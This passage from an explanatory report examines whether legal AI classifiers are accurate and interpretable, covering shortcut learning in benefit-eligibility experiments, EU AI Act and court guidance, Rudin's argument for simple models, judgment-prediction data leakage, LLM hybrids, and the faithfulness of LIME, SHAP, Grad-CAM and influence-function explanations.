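*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) showed this by repeating a 1993 experiment with an invented law. The law lets a person claim money for visiting their spouse in hospital if they meet six conditions. They must have reached pension age (60 for women, 65 for men), have paid at least four of the last five contributions, be married to the patient, be in the UK and have less than £3,000. They must also live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient. The researchers generated the applicants from the law itself, so they knew the right answer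 for each one and the reason for it.

Researchers trained small neural networks on 2,400 applicants, half of them eligible. The networks classified about 99% of new applicants correctly. The researchers then made test sets in which applicants met five conditions and only the sixth varied. When only the distance condition varied, the networks were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

The high score was possible because ineligible applicants usually failed several conditions at once, about four on average. An applicant at the wrong distance was probably also too young or short of contributions. Given how the researchers generated the data, fewer than one in a hundred applicants meant to fail on distance would have met all five other conditions. A program that checked only four of the six conditions could score 98.95%.

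The table gives the accuracy of the simplest network in percent. The last row is for training data in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Test where each refusal has one cause | Only age and sex vary | Only patient type and distance vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary applicants | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary applicants | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
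| 50,000, one cause per refusal | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Training the network on twenty times as much ordinary data raised its score on ordinary cases to 99.8%, but it still applied either condition poorly. Training it on better-chosen examples mostly fixed the problem, although choosing them required someone who already knew the rule.

The researchers repeated the test with real law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must repair damage they caused. They reduced these to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases were 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary tests. One legal condition is that the act must be imputable to the person, for example because the person was at fault. When only this condition was missing, there was no duty to pay, but the researchers report that the most elaborate network got 87.5% of these cases wrong. Their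 accuracy figures for the same test, 91% to 94%, imply a lower error rate, between half and three-quarters. On either figure, the network had largely failed to learn that people are not liable for acts that cannot be attributed to them.

The cause was probably a shortage of examples. Imputability is the only unmet condition in just 16 of the 912 possible cases without a duty to pay, so a training set with 250 cases without a duty to pay would include about four of them. A court should give this weakness more weight than the network's high overall accuracy. Parties often concede most of the conditions and dispute only one, so the cases that reach a judge may well be the kind the network gets wrong.

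A list of important features would not reliably have exposed the problem. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME to the hospital-visit networks. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary applicants, SHAP gave distance no more weight than random noise, which correctly suggested that the network had not learned the condition. For the network trained on 50,000, SHAP gave both distance and patient type high weights. A reader would have concluded that this network had learned the condition, but it applied the condition correctly in only 64% of the test cases.

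These experiments used artificial data with no text, and networks that are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show how often working classifiers have such gaps. A decision tree trained on the same applicants could have the same gaps, but someone who knew the law could read the tree and notice that it had no question about distance.

The researchers' own remedy also works on a black box. An expert writes test cases that vary one condition and checks the answers. For a routing tool, staff could take a brief in an employment case, replace the name of the law firm and see whether the proposed chamber changes. If most of a firm's cases are about employment, its name predicts the right chamber very well until the firm takes on a commercial dispute. A party outside the court could run this test only if the court let them use the program.

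Hidden bias is a special case of the same fault. Nolet de Brauwere describes a program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's neighbourhood or social origin and reports a very precise percentage. He doubts that publishing algorithms would let judges and parties check them for bias. He is probably right about a neural network or a large forest of decision trees, but he is too pessimistic about a list of ten rules, where anyone can see that one of them uses a postcode.

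### What the rules for courts require

The European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems, a non-binding text that CEPEJ adopted in 2018, has five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and control by the user. Under the transparency principle, people should be able to access and understand a system's methods, but trade secrets may prevent full technical disclosure. Suppliers can instead explain in clear language how the system produces its results, how well it performs and what errors to expect. A black-box classifier could therefore comply if its supplier documents it honestly.

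The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) is binding and sorts systems by risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. The outcome tool is clearly one of these. Suppliers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must allow for human oversight, but the Act does not require an interpretable model. People affected by a decision can ask what role the system played.

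The Act's exceptions are wide. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a human assessment. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so a COMPAS-style score would still be high-risk. The Act's preamble also excludes purely administrative help that doesn't affect justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments. Routing with a human check is almost certainly not high-risk. OLGA, the Stuttgart court's system for sorting diesel appeals, is harder to place, since it extracts facts for judges but leaves the legal assessment to them.

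According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also exclude systems that lawyers use from the high-risk class, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. On that reading, these duties do not apply to predictive coding.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but they don't apply yet because an amending law from July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone systems such as court software as 2 December 2027. In December 2026, a European court that bought an opaque tool for predicting outcomes would have to rely on data protection law, its national law and the right to a fair trial.

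The Cour de cassation expects the Act to matter little to courts even then. Its 2025 report concludes that the exceptions are so numerous and broad that most of the uses considered for the justice system will probably escape the high-risk class. It therefore relies on its own criteria for evaluating a proposed tool:

- Ethical criteria cover fundamental rights and frugality in computing power.
- Legal criteria cover the AI Act and data protection.
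- Functional criteria ask what the tool would gain in quality or efficiency.
- Technical and economic criteria cover the availability of data, feasibility and cost.

Ethical criteria take priority over the others. The report also stresses that AI should help only at a judge's request and under the judge's control, from analysing the file to drafting the decision. It found no need for decision aids at the court, partly because the judges there are so specialised. The court would therefore have no use for a tool that predicts outcomes, even a transparent one.

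The judiciary of England and Wales emphasises checking AI outputs. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, October 2026) allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace judges' reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools with web access disabled. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the statement's requirement that the judge responsible review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

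Verification works well for the tasks in the English pilots, such as summaries, transcripts and chronologies, because the judge can compare the output with the documents. A judge can't verify a prediction such as "82% likely to fail" this way, because the file contains no figure to compare it with and the true answer is the decision the judge has yet to make. A rule that judges must verify every output would, taken literally, rule out unexplained predictions.

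### Are judges any more transparent?

Some scholars think the concern is exaggerated. In *The black box problem revisited* (2023), Bartosz Brożek, Michał Furman and colleagues argue that the black-box problem is superficial because it combines four separate problems. A system may be opaque, work in a way that is strange to human minds, behave unpredictably, or make decisions that lack justification. They dismiss opacity because people cannot directly observe each other's thinking either, yet still deal with each other and with courts. They also dismiss the lack of justification, because a legal argument can justify a decision regardless of how the decision was reached. They accept that strangeness and unpredictability cause real difficulties.

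The American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote in 1929 that judges reach decisions by a hunch and then work out the reasons. If that is even partly true, a written judgment resembles a post hoc explanation, and it seems unfair to require software to show how it actually reached its answer when the law has never secured the same from people.

Porębski replies that the law requires only the judge's declared motives, which other courts can examine, and not the neurobiology of the decision. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it is a large concession, because if declared reasons suffice for a judge, a judge who adopts and defends a sound argument drafted with the help of an opaque program has arguably met the duty to give reasons as well. On that narrow question, Brożek and his co-authors have a strong case.

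Nolet de Brauwere replies that litigants can fight a judge's bias but have no comparable way to fight a hidden bias in an algorithm. They know that judges have weaknesses, and they can argue against a judge's apparent leanings in their pleadings, ask a judge who seems partial to step down, and appeal to a different judge or a panel of three. A judge who gives a reason must also follow it in the next similar case or explain why it doesn't apply, but a classifier's template sentence puts nobody under that obligation. A flaw in a national tool also affects everyone's cases, while one judge's private prejudice affects only that judge's.

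Even without seeing how a program works, a tester can run it on a thousand nearly identical cases in minutes to find out whether a defendant's neighbourhood affects its answers, which nobody could do with a judge. Opacity is therefore less of an obstacle to finding a program's faults than to finding a judge's, provided that the court or an outside auditor runs the tests.

Testing a program on many cases shows how it behaves overall, but not whether it was wrong about a particular defendant. Porębski would be strictest in criminal courts, where he proposes using only interpretable models that are simple enough to follow in practice, which excludes a decision tree with 10,000 nodes. Criminal courts must resolve remaining doubts in the defendant's favour, and an approximate explanation leaves a doubt about the tool itself, which might lead to acquittals. In civil cases, where he gives more weight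 to efficiency, he would consider black boxes with good post hoc explanations. The line between criminal and civil law is a crude measure of what is at stake, since a family court can remove a child from its parents and a criminal court often imposes only a fine.

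## Does an interpretable classifier lose accuracy on legal text?

Porębski's proposal that criminal courts use only models simple enough to follow would have little downside if such models were as accurate as the alternatives. In the Spanish study, a single tree trailed the forest by about 21 points on criminal judgments, which suggests a large loss of accuracy, though the study's settings put the tree at a disadvantage. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that the loss is usually small or zero, and calls the belief in a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth".

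### Rudin's case for simple models

Her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS used the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to build an alternative model that fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The two models have similar rates of false positives and false negatives, so the extra factors in COMPAS add little, although neither model is necessarily accurate enough for a judge to rely on.

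CORELS looks for the list of rules that gives the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The developer sets $\lambda$, the penalty for each rule. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one error per hundred cases.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1%. Reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data improved accuracy more, and the most accurate final models were small. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and one won a prize.

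Rudin's theoretical argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models that come close to the best accuracy on a given set of data. Forests, neural networks and SVMs work quite differently but often score about the same on the same data, which suggests that the Rashomon set is often large. A large set probably includes at least one simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory to test, and it doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for any particular problem.

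All these examples use tables of recorded facts, such as age, debts and past arrests, and Rudin makes her claim mainly for such data. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the raw inputs are pixels and sound files. Legal texts fall in between. A count of the word "mortgage" has a meaning that the brightness of one pixel lacks, but a judgment contains thousands of different words, and a small tree can check only a few of them. A tree must also be larger when there are more categories. The Florida list had two possible answers, while a tree that sorts judgments into 50 areas of law needs at least 49 questions to have an ending for each area.

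A developer can train the classifier on the words of each case, or on a short table of facts that someone has first extracted from it. Rudin's argument applies directly to classifiers trained on the table, but only loosely to those trained on the words.

### Forecasts from coded facts

The Supreme Court Forecasting Project, which used six facts about each case, is an early example of the second approach. The project trained decision trees on the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*). Before oral argument in each case of the term that began in October 2002, the trees forecast whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision. The researchers also asked 83 legal experts, 38 of whom had clerked for Supreme Court justices, to forecast cases in their own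 fields, and let them read whatever they liked.

The trees predicted 51 of 68 outcomes correctly, or 75%, while the experts were right in 59% of their 171 forecasts. On the votes of individual justices, the two were almost equally accurate, at 66.7% for the trees and 67.9% for the experts.

The trees' lead over the experts is uncertain. When the researchers took the experts' majority view on each case and assumed that tied cases would have split in the usual proportion, the experts' score rose to about 65%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. The Court reversed in 63% of cases in the 35 terms up to about 2015, so always predicting reversal would have matched or beaten many experts. With only 68 cases, the trees' 75% score has a margin of error of about ten points.

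Two cases from that term concerned the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan. The first question in the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was whether the lower court's decision was liberal. It was in both cases, so the tree forecast that she would vote to reverse both. The forecast was right about undergraduate admissions (*Gratz v. Bollinger*) and wrong about the law school (*Grutter v. Bollinger*). Anyone reading the tree can see that it could not tell the cases apart, because all six recorded facts were the same. The experts did better on narrow procedural questions, which probably depended on details that the six facts left out.

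Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, instead used a random forest and covered about 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015. Their inputs were also coded facts rather than text, but they had far more of them, about 1,500 columns for each vote. The forest started with 125 trees, gained five each term, and was rebuilt from scratch when a justice joined or left. For each term, the program learned only from earlier terms.

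The forest predicted 70.2% of outcomes correctly. A rule that always guessed the most common outcome of the previous ten years was right 67.5% of the time. The researchers chose ten years because it worked best in hindsight, which gave the rule an unfair advantage. But the forest did less well compared with simple guessing under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005.

These two studies don't show whether a forest is more accurate than a small tree, because their scores, 75% and 70.2%, come from different cases. Katz and colleagues report that forests beat SVMs and simple neural networks in their tests, but they give no result for a single small tree.

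### Words as inputs

Studies of legal text mostly report the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall for each category.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Micro-F1 pools the predictions for all categories, so common categories dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the categories' separate F1 scores, so a category with ten documents counts as much as one with a thousand. A classifier that never predicts rare categories can have a high micro-F1 but a low macro-F1.

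*A comparative study of automated legal text classification using random forests* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sorted 30,000 US court decisions into 50 areas of law. It compared neural networks with random forests that used either weighted counts of words and phrases or "domain concepts", nouns that a formula selects as typical of legal texts.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
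| Forest, words and phrases | 47.0 | 29.8 |
| Best neural network | 49.2 | 44.1 |
| Forest, all 9,811 domain concepts | 84.5 | 68.4 |
| Forest, best 400 domain concepts | 86.0 | 83.2 |

A forest with well-chosen features beat the networks by more than 35 points, but there are good reasons to doubt this comparison. The researchers limited the networks' input to 128 items, while the decisions averaged around 4,000 words. They also extracted the concepts from the whole collection, including the test documents. The formula for a concept's weight in a document includes its score for a particular area of law. If they used the score for each test document's own area, the features contained part of the answer.

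The list of concepts adds to the doubt. The top ten for family law include "trooper", "asylum" and a stem of "telecommunications", but neither "divorce" nor "custody". The highest-ranked concept overall is "leixing", the Chinese word for "type" written in Latin letters, which is probably left over from preparing the data. A lawyer reading this list would suspect a fault that can't be seen from the 86% score, which is a reason to use readable features whatever their effect on accuracy.

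The first two rows of the table give a somewhat fairer comparison. With plain words, the forest came within about two points of the best network on accuracy but fell 14 points behind on macro-F1, so it did much worse on small categories.

Clavié and Alphonsus (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Baseline*, compared SVMs with BERT on LexGLUE, a public collection of tests on legal texts. BERT is a neural network trained on large amounts of general text and then adapted to a specific task. It was a leading model at the time, but much larger models have since overtaken it. Legal-BERT is a version trained on legal texts. Each cell gives micro-F1, then macro-F1, in percent.

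| Task | SVM | Legal-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights: articles violated | 66.3 / 55.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |
| European Court of Human Rights: articles allegedly violated | 76.0 / 65.4 | 80.6 / 77.2 |
| US Supreme Court: 14 issue areas | 74.4 / 64.5 | 76.2 / 65.8 |
| EU laws: 100 subject labels | 65.7 / 49.0 | 72.2 / 56.2 |
| Contract clauses: topic | 88.0 / 82.6 | 88.1 / 82.7 |
| Online terms of service: unfair clauses | 95.1 / 75.9 | 97.4 / 83.4 |
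| Average | 77.6 / 65.4 | 81.0 / 71.7 |

The SVM scored 3.4 points lower on average in micro-F1 and 6.3 points lower in macro-F1. The two were level on contract clauses, and the SVM beat ordinary BERT, which scored 70.5, at classifying Supreme Court cases by issue area. BERT models had the clearest advantage where some categories had few examples.

Clavié and Alphonsus also calculated that the best BERT model avoided 18% of the SVM's errors on legal texts and 85% on general texts such as film reviews and news. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because their SVM scores for the general texts came from a separate study of classifiers for small data sets, while the BERT scores came from a model tuned for those tests. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that legal text is special, but the scores on the six legal tasks don't depend on it.

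These results support using a simple, low-compute classifier for filing. They are weaker evidence for readable classifiers, because neither comparison tested a decision tree or rule list that a lawyer could read in full.

### Predicting a decision that the judge has already written

A classifier can also score highly because of the text it reads. For example, the French rulings contained stock phrases that revealed their outcomes. *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain* (Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues, 2017) even estimated rulings' dates from their text, with an F1 score of 87%.

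Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions and found that only 12, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting. Only seven of those 12 used text. The other 159 papers typically predicted the outcome of a published judgment from its own "facts" section.

A judge writes that section after hearing the evidence, settling disputed facts and choosing the ones that matter under the relevant law, so it isn't a neutral account, though it may look like one. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing has only the client's version of events and perhaps the other side's.

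Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) measured the difference on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes summaries of some applications soon after receiving them. A BERT model reached an F1 score of 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments, but only 0.64 on the early summaries. The 12 sound studies in the review scored between 56% and 79%, on various measures. They include the Supreme Court forecasts, because the inputs to those forecasts were available before the decision.

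Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, stress that the data determine which of three tasks a program can perform: finding the outcome stated in a judgment, sorting judgments by outcome using the rest of their text, or forecasting the outcome of an undecided case. Only forecasting helps a lawyer decide whether to settle.

The two human rights tasks in LexGLUE use facts from final judgments, so the SVM's loss of about five points there is not reliable evidence of how the models would compare at forecasting. This problem does not arise for a program that labels published judgments for a database, because it will read the same kind of text that its developers tested it on.

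More recent work uses only the record as it stood at the time. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) does this for 102,721 American civil cases, describing each court document by 98 features. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled 34%, so a classifier has to beat the 44% accuracy of always predicting that the plaintiff loses. An accuracy of 60% would be a real improvement on that baseline, but in the US Supreme Court it would be worse than always predicting "reverse".

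### Large language models

*Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) tests seven LLMs without giving them any labelled examples. Its baseline, logistic regression, needed 5,000 labelled documents from each of three periods and used 162,152 words and word pairs. An LLM may therefore be the only practical choice for a court without labelled documents. The Cour de cassation has 15 years of recorded routing decisions, so it can use either method.

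The evidence on accuracy is mixed. According to *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025), LLMs tested on Indian Supreme Court cases identified the relevant statutes better than the baseline models but predicted outcomes worse, and their answers showed gender and religious bias. In an experiment described in *DRAssist* (2025), LLMs such as GPT-4 predicted judgments more accurately when a search system supplied them with similar past cases. But the search system could do better by itself than with an LLM making the final choice. The search system is also easier to check, because a lawyer can read the cases it found.

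GPT-4 is several generations old, so its losses to other classifiers are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Good results also need caution. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-4o predicted outcomes accurately when given the facts of a case and computer-generated arguments for both sides. If those facts came from the judgments, Medvedeva and McBride's objection applies to an LLM as much as to an SVM.

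The results of a simple model can also depend on how a researcher sets it up. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) includes two versions of logistic regression that choose the statutes relevant to a case. On one data set, the standard version found 21% of the relevant statutes, and 75% of its suggestions were right. A version that gave rare statutes more weight found 66%, but only 30% of its suggestions were right. A lawyer who checks every suggestion would probably prefer the second version, but a program that acts on suggestions unchecked would need the first. The study also found that LLMs did better when asked to reason step by step, especially a smaller one, though this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

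None of this evidence shows how much accuracy a court would now lose by choosing a small readable model over the best LLM. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She also suggests a stricter rule that would ban a black box from high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A court could follow the milder rule voluntarily by testing both kinds of model on 1,000 of its own labelled briefs, though a gap of less than two or three percentage points in that sample could easily be due to chance.

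### Letting an LLM read and a small tree decide

A hybrid system could avoid much of the trade-off. The LLM reads the document and answers a few fixed questions, and a small tree or rule list uses the answers to choose the category. For the Ruiz judgment, the questions might be "Does the claim rest on an agreement between the parties?" and "Do the parties dispute who owns the property?" The answers are yes and no, so the tree returns contract law. Replacing "contract" with "agreement" changed the result of the word-counting tree, but it would not change the result here.

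The LLM would then supply the short table of meaningful facts that Rudin's argument requires. The LLM would remain a black box, but a clerk could check each answer against the judgment, much as judges in Stuttgart check the facts that OLGA extracts.

Researchers in AI and law have long worked with such features, which they call legal factors: recurring facts that strengthen one side's case. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) cites a 2009 paper by Kevin Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus on classifying case texts and predicting outcomes. LLMs may make the reading step much cheaper. *Silicon Formalism* reports that GPT-4o and LLaMA accurately identified the key factors in opinions on the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches. It also describes a system for Chinese private lending cases in which GPT-4 extracts the facts and a neural network predicts the judgment. The neural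 network is another black box, however, and the accuracy of a system that uses a readable model for the prediction remains to be shown.

Errors in the reading step would limit that accuracy. If a tree asks three questions and the LLM answers each correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, all three answers would be right for about 86% of documents. The final accuracy could be somewhat higher, because a wrong answer doesn't always lead to the wrong category.

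The choice of questions matters more. Medvedeva and McBride criticise a system that uses a readable tree of legal factors to determine whether a trial was fair under the European Convention on Human Rights. Its users must answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority, so they supply part of the decision that the system is supposed to predict. Having an LLM answer them instead would hide the contested judgment inside the black box and leave the tree with little to decide. A hybrid of LLM and tree is much better suited to questions whose answers are stated in the text, such as the type of claim, the sum at stake or the date of a contract. If the LLM misreads one of these, a clerk can correct the answer and rerun the tree.

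## Do explanations show what the classifier actually did?

A clerk can rerun a small decision tree by hand, but many accurate classifiers of legal text are far too large for that. Their suppliers turn to post hoc explanations, most of which mark certain words in a document as the reason for the classifier's answer. Whether those words actually led to the answer depends on how the explanation method picked them.

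### How the methods pick words

LIME works without access to the inside of a classifier. It makes many copies of a document with some of the words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and fits a simple linear model to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. LIME looks for the scores $b_j$ that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\Bigl(f(z) - b_0 - \sum_j b_j z_j\Bigr)^2$$

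Here $z$ is one copy, $z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is still in it and 0 if not, $f(z)$ is the classifier's output, and $w(z)$ is the weight the copy gets for its closeness to the original. The words with the largest scores become the explanation.

In this example, an invented classifier reads the sentence "The bank claims the debt under the mortgage contract" and outputs the probability that it belongs to contract law. To keep the arithmetic short, only "mortgage" and "contract" can be deleted. The last two columns give the weights under a broad and a narrow setting of LIME.

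| Copy of the sentence | Probability of contract law | Broad weight | Narrow weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words present | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Without "mortgage" | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Without "contract" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Without either | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With the broad setting, "contract" scores +0.63 and "mortgage" scores −0.07, so "mortgage" appears to count against contract law. With the narrow setting, the scores are +0.75 and +0.05, so "mortgage" appears to count in its favor. Both calculations are correct. They differ because deleting "mortgage" lowers the probability when "contract" is present and raises it when "contract" is absent, and a linear model gives each word only one weight.

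SHAP averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added, using the formula given earlier for forests. Adding "mortgage" to the sentence changes the probability by −0.40 if "contract" is absent and by +0.10 if it is present, for an average of −0.15. "Contract" gets +0.55, and the two scores add up to the rise from 0.50 to 0.90. SHAP also needs a rule for removing a word. A developer can delete the word, replace it with a blank marker or fill the gap from other documents, and the scores depend on that choice.

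Gradient heat maps do need access to the inside of the model, which has to be a neural network. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one internal number rose slightly. Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, suits convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors called filters along the text. Each filter $k$ produces a number $A_{k,t}$ at each position $t$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the category's score $y$ over all $T$ positions to get a weight for each filter, then adds up the weighted numbers at each position:

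$$a_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{k,t}}, \qquad h_t = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k a_k A_{k,t}\Bigr)$$

The words with the highest $h_t$ get the strongest color. The formula sets negative totals to zero, so the heat map leaves out whatever counted against the answer. The Vigo program's sentences also leave this out.

*Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline* (Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski, 2020) applies Grad-CAM heat maps to single legal sentences. One of its data sets contains sentences from 50 decisions on American veterans' claims for post-traumatic stress disorder, sorted into six roles such as evidence, reasoning and legal rule. In one evidence sentence that the network classified correctly, the heat map highlighted "medical records", as a lawyer would hope.

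Two of the networks differed only in how they turned words into numbers, and had accuracies of 70% and 84% on the veterans' sentences. On average, about half of the words marked by either network's heat map were marked by both. With a stricter cut-off for marking a word, the overlap fell to 30%. The heat maps could still be faithful, since the two networks may have used different words.

Their check on whether the marked words mattered is weak. They listed the words that Grad-CAM rated most important in the training sentences, deleted every other word from the test sentences, and found that accuracy held up, at 70% for one network and 85% for another. But a word made the list if it mattered in any training sentence, so this filtering removed little. In the published example, "However, this evidence does not make it clear and unmistakable" lost only its last word. A fairer test would have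 compared the list with a random one of the same length.

### Deleting the marked words

The usual test of faithfulness has two parts. A researcher runs the classifier on the marked words alone, to see whether they are enough for the answer, and then on the document without them, to see whether the answer needs them. The two results are called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, scale both against a text with every word blanked out. Leaving aside some limits that keep the scores in range, the formulas come to:

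$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{p_{\text{marked}} - p_{\text{blank}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{blank}}}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{rest}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{blank}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer. Suppose $p$ is 0.90 for the full text, 0.50 for a blank text, 0.80 for the marked words alone and 0.60 for the remaining words. Both scores are then 0.75.

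Namazov and colleagues trained Legal-BERT on the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, half with a violation and half without, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77. They then compared ways of marking passages, including random marking, LIME, attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how strongly each word affects the processing of the others) and MaRC, a method that searches for passages.

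| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, marked passages only | F1, marked passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

A faithful method should score high in the first three columns and low in the last, but the ranking of the methods depends on the test. On sufficiency and comprehensiveness, LIME was barely better than marking passages at random, yet removing the passages it marked lowered the F1 score more than removing those marked by any other method. Attention weights look no better than chance in the first two columns, but the classifier did best when given only the passages they marked. Attention weights again did better than MaRC when the researchers deleted the marked words and retrained the classifier without them.

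MaRC's lead in the first two columns is less impressive than it looks, because those scores measure qualities MaRC optimizes for. It searches for passages that are sufficient, comprehensive and short. The methods also marked different amounts of text, which affects the scores.

The random row shows a problem with deletion itself. Removing random passages lowered the classifier's confidence about 45% as much as blanking the entire text did. A network trained on whole documents may be reacting to the gaps as well as to the missing content. Retraining on documents with passages removed addresses this, but it produces a different model from the one used in the litigant's case.

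In 2024, Staliūnaitė and colleagues also compared explanation methods for outcome prediction. Namazov and colleagues object that no legal experts took part in that comparison. They also had experts judge the extracts from their own study, but that tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Tracing a prediction to earlier cases

Lawyers in common-law countries argue from precedents, so a list of highlighted words is an odd sort of reason to offer them. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, looked for the training cases behind each prediction instead. The direct way to measure a training case's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. With more than 8,000 training cases, that would mean retraining more than 8,000 times, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from a single trained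 model:

$$\iota(z, z') = -\nabla \ell_{z'}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_{z}$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output for a case is from the right outcome. The gradients $\nabla \ell$ give the directions in which the training case $z$ and the new case $z'$ would each push the model's weights, and $H$ describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. The score estimates how the loss on the new case would change if the training case counted for slightly more.

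One study applied a scoring method to models trained on European Court of Human Rights cases and compared the scores with the precedents that judges use. It counted a precedent as "applied" if it had the same outcome as the new case and as "distinguished" if it had the opposite one. The highest correlation in its main results was 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Even that figure makes the models look better than they are, because it uses the loose definition of a precedent. This definition covers every earlier case where the applicants relied on the same articles, whether or not a judge cited it. Training pulls a model towards the outcomes of its training cases, so earlier cases about the same article with the same outcome will tend to support a prediction even without any legal reasoning. For precedents that judges cited, no correlation was above 0.013.

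The rank correlation of 0.013 doesn't by itself show that the models ignored the cases judges cited, because judges cite so few. If a judge cited five of 8,000 cases and a model relied on those five more than on any others, the rank correlation across all 8,000 would still be only about 0.04.

The result on distinguished precedents is more informative, because a judge who distinguishes a case has to find the difference between two similar sets of facts. Even under the loose definition, the correlations here were between −0.03 and 0.02. The model with the highest F1 score, 0.68, had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the one with the lowest, 0.64, had 0.137. Someone who chooses an outcome predictor by its test score could therefore end up with the one whose use of past cases is further from a judge's.

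### Why they are weak evidence in a dispute

LIME, run with two different settings, and SHAP gave the word "mortgage" three different scores in a nine-word sentence, and none of the three calculations was mistaken. This disagreement is manageable for a developer looking for faults in a classifier, who can run several methods and see where they differ. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that it becomes serious when the person who receives the explanation wants to challenge the decision. The party that runs the model then chooses the explanation, and has a strong incentive to choose one that is hard to attack.

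Whoever produces an explanation can choose the method, its settings (such as whether LIME uses broad or narrow weights) and, for SHAP, the reference data, meaning the cases against which it compares the person. One paper explained a single prediction by a single model in four ways, using a public data set about income. SHAP gave the first of 12 features a large share of the credit, while DiCE put the ninth at the top. In the paper's toy example with two population groups, changing SHAP's reference data from one group to both moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

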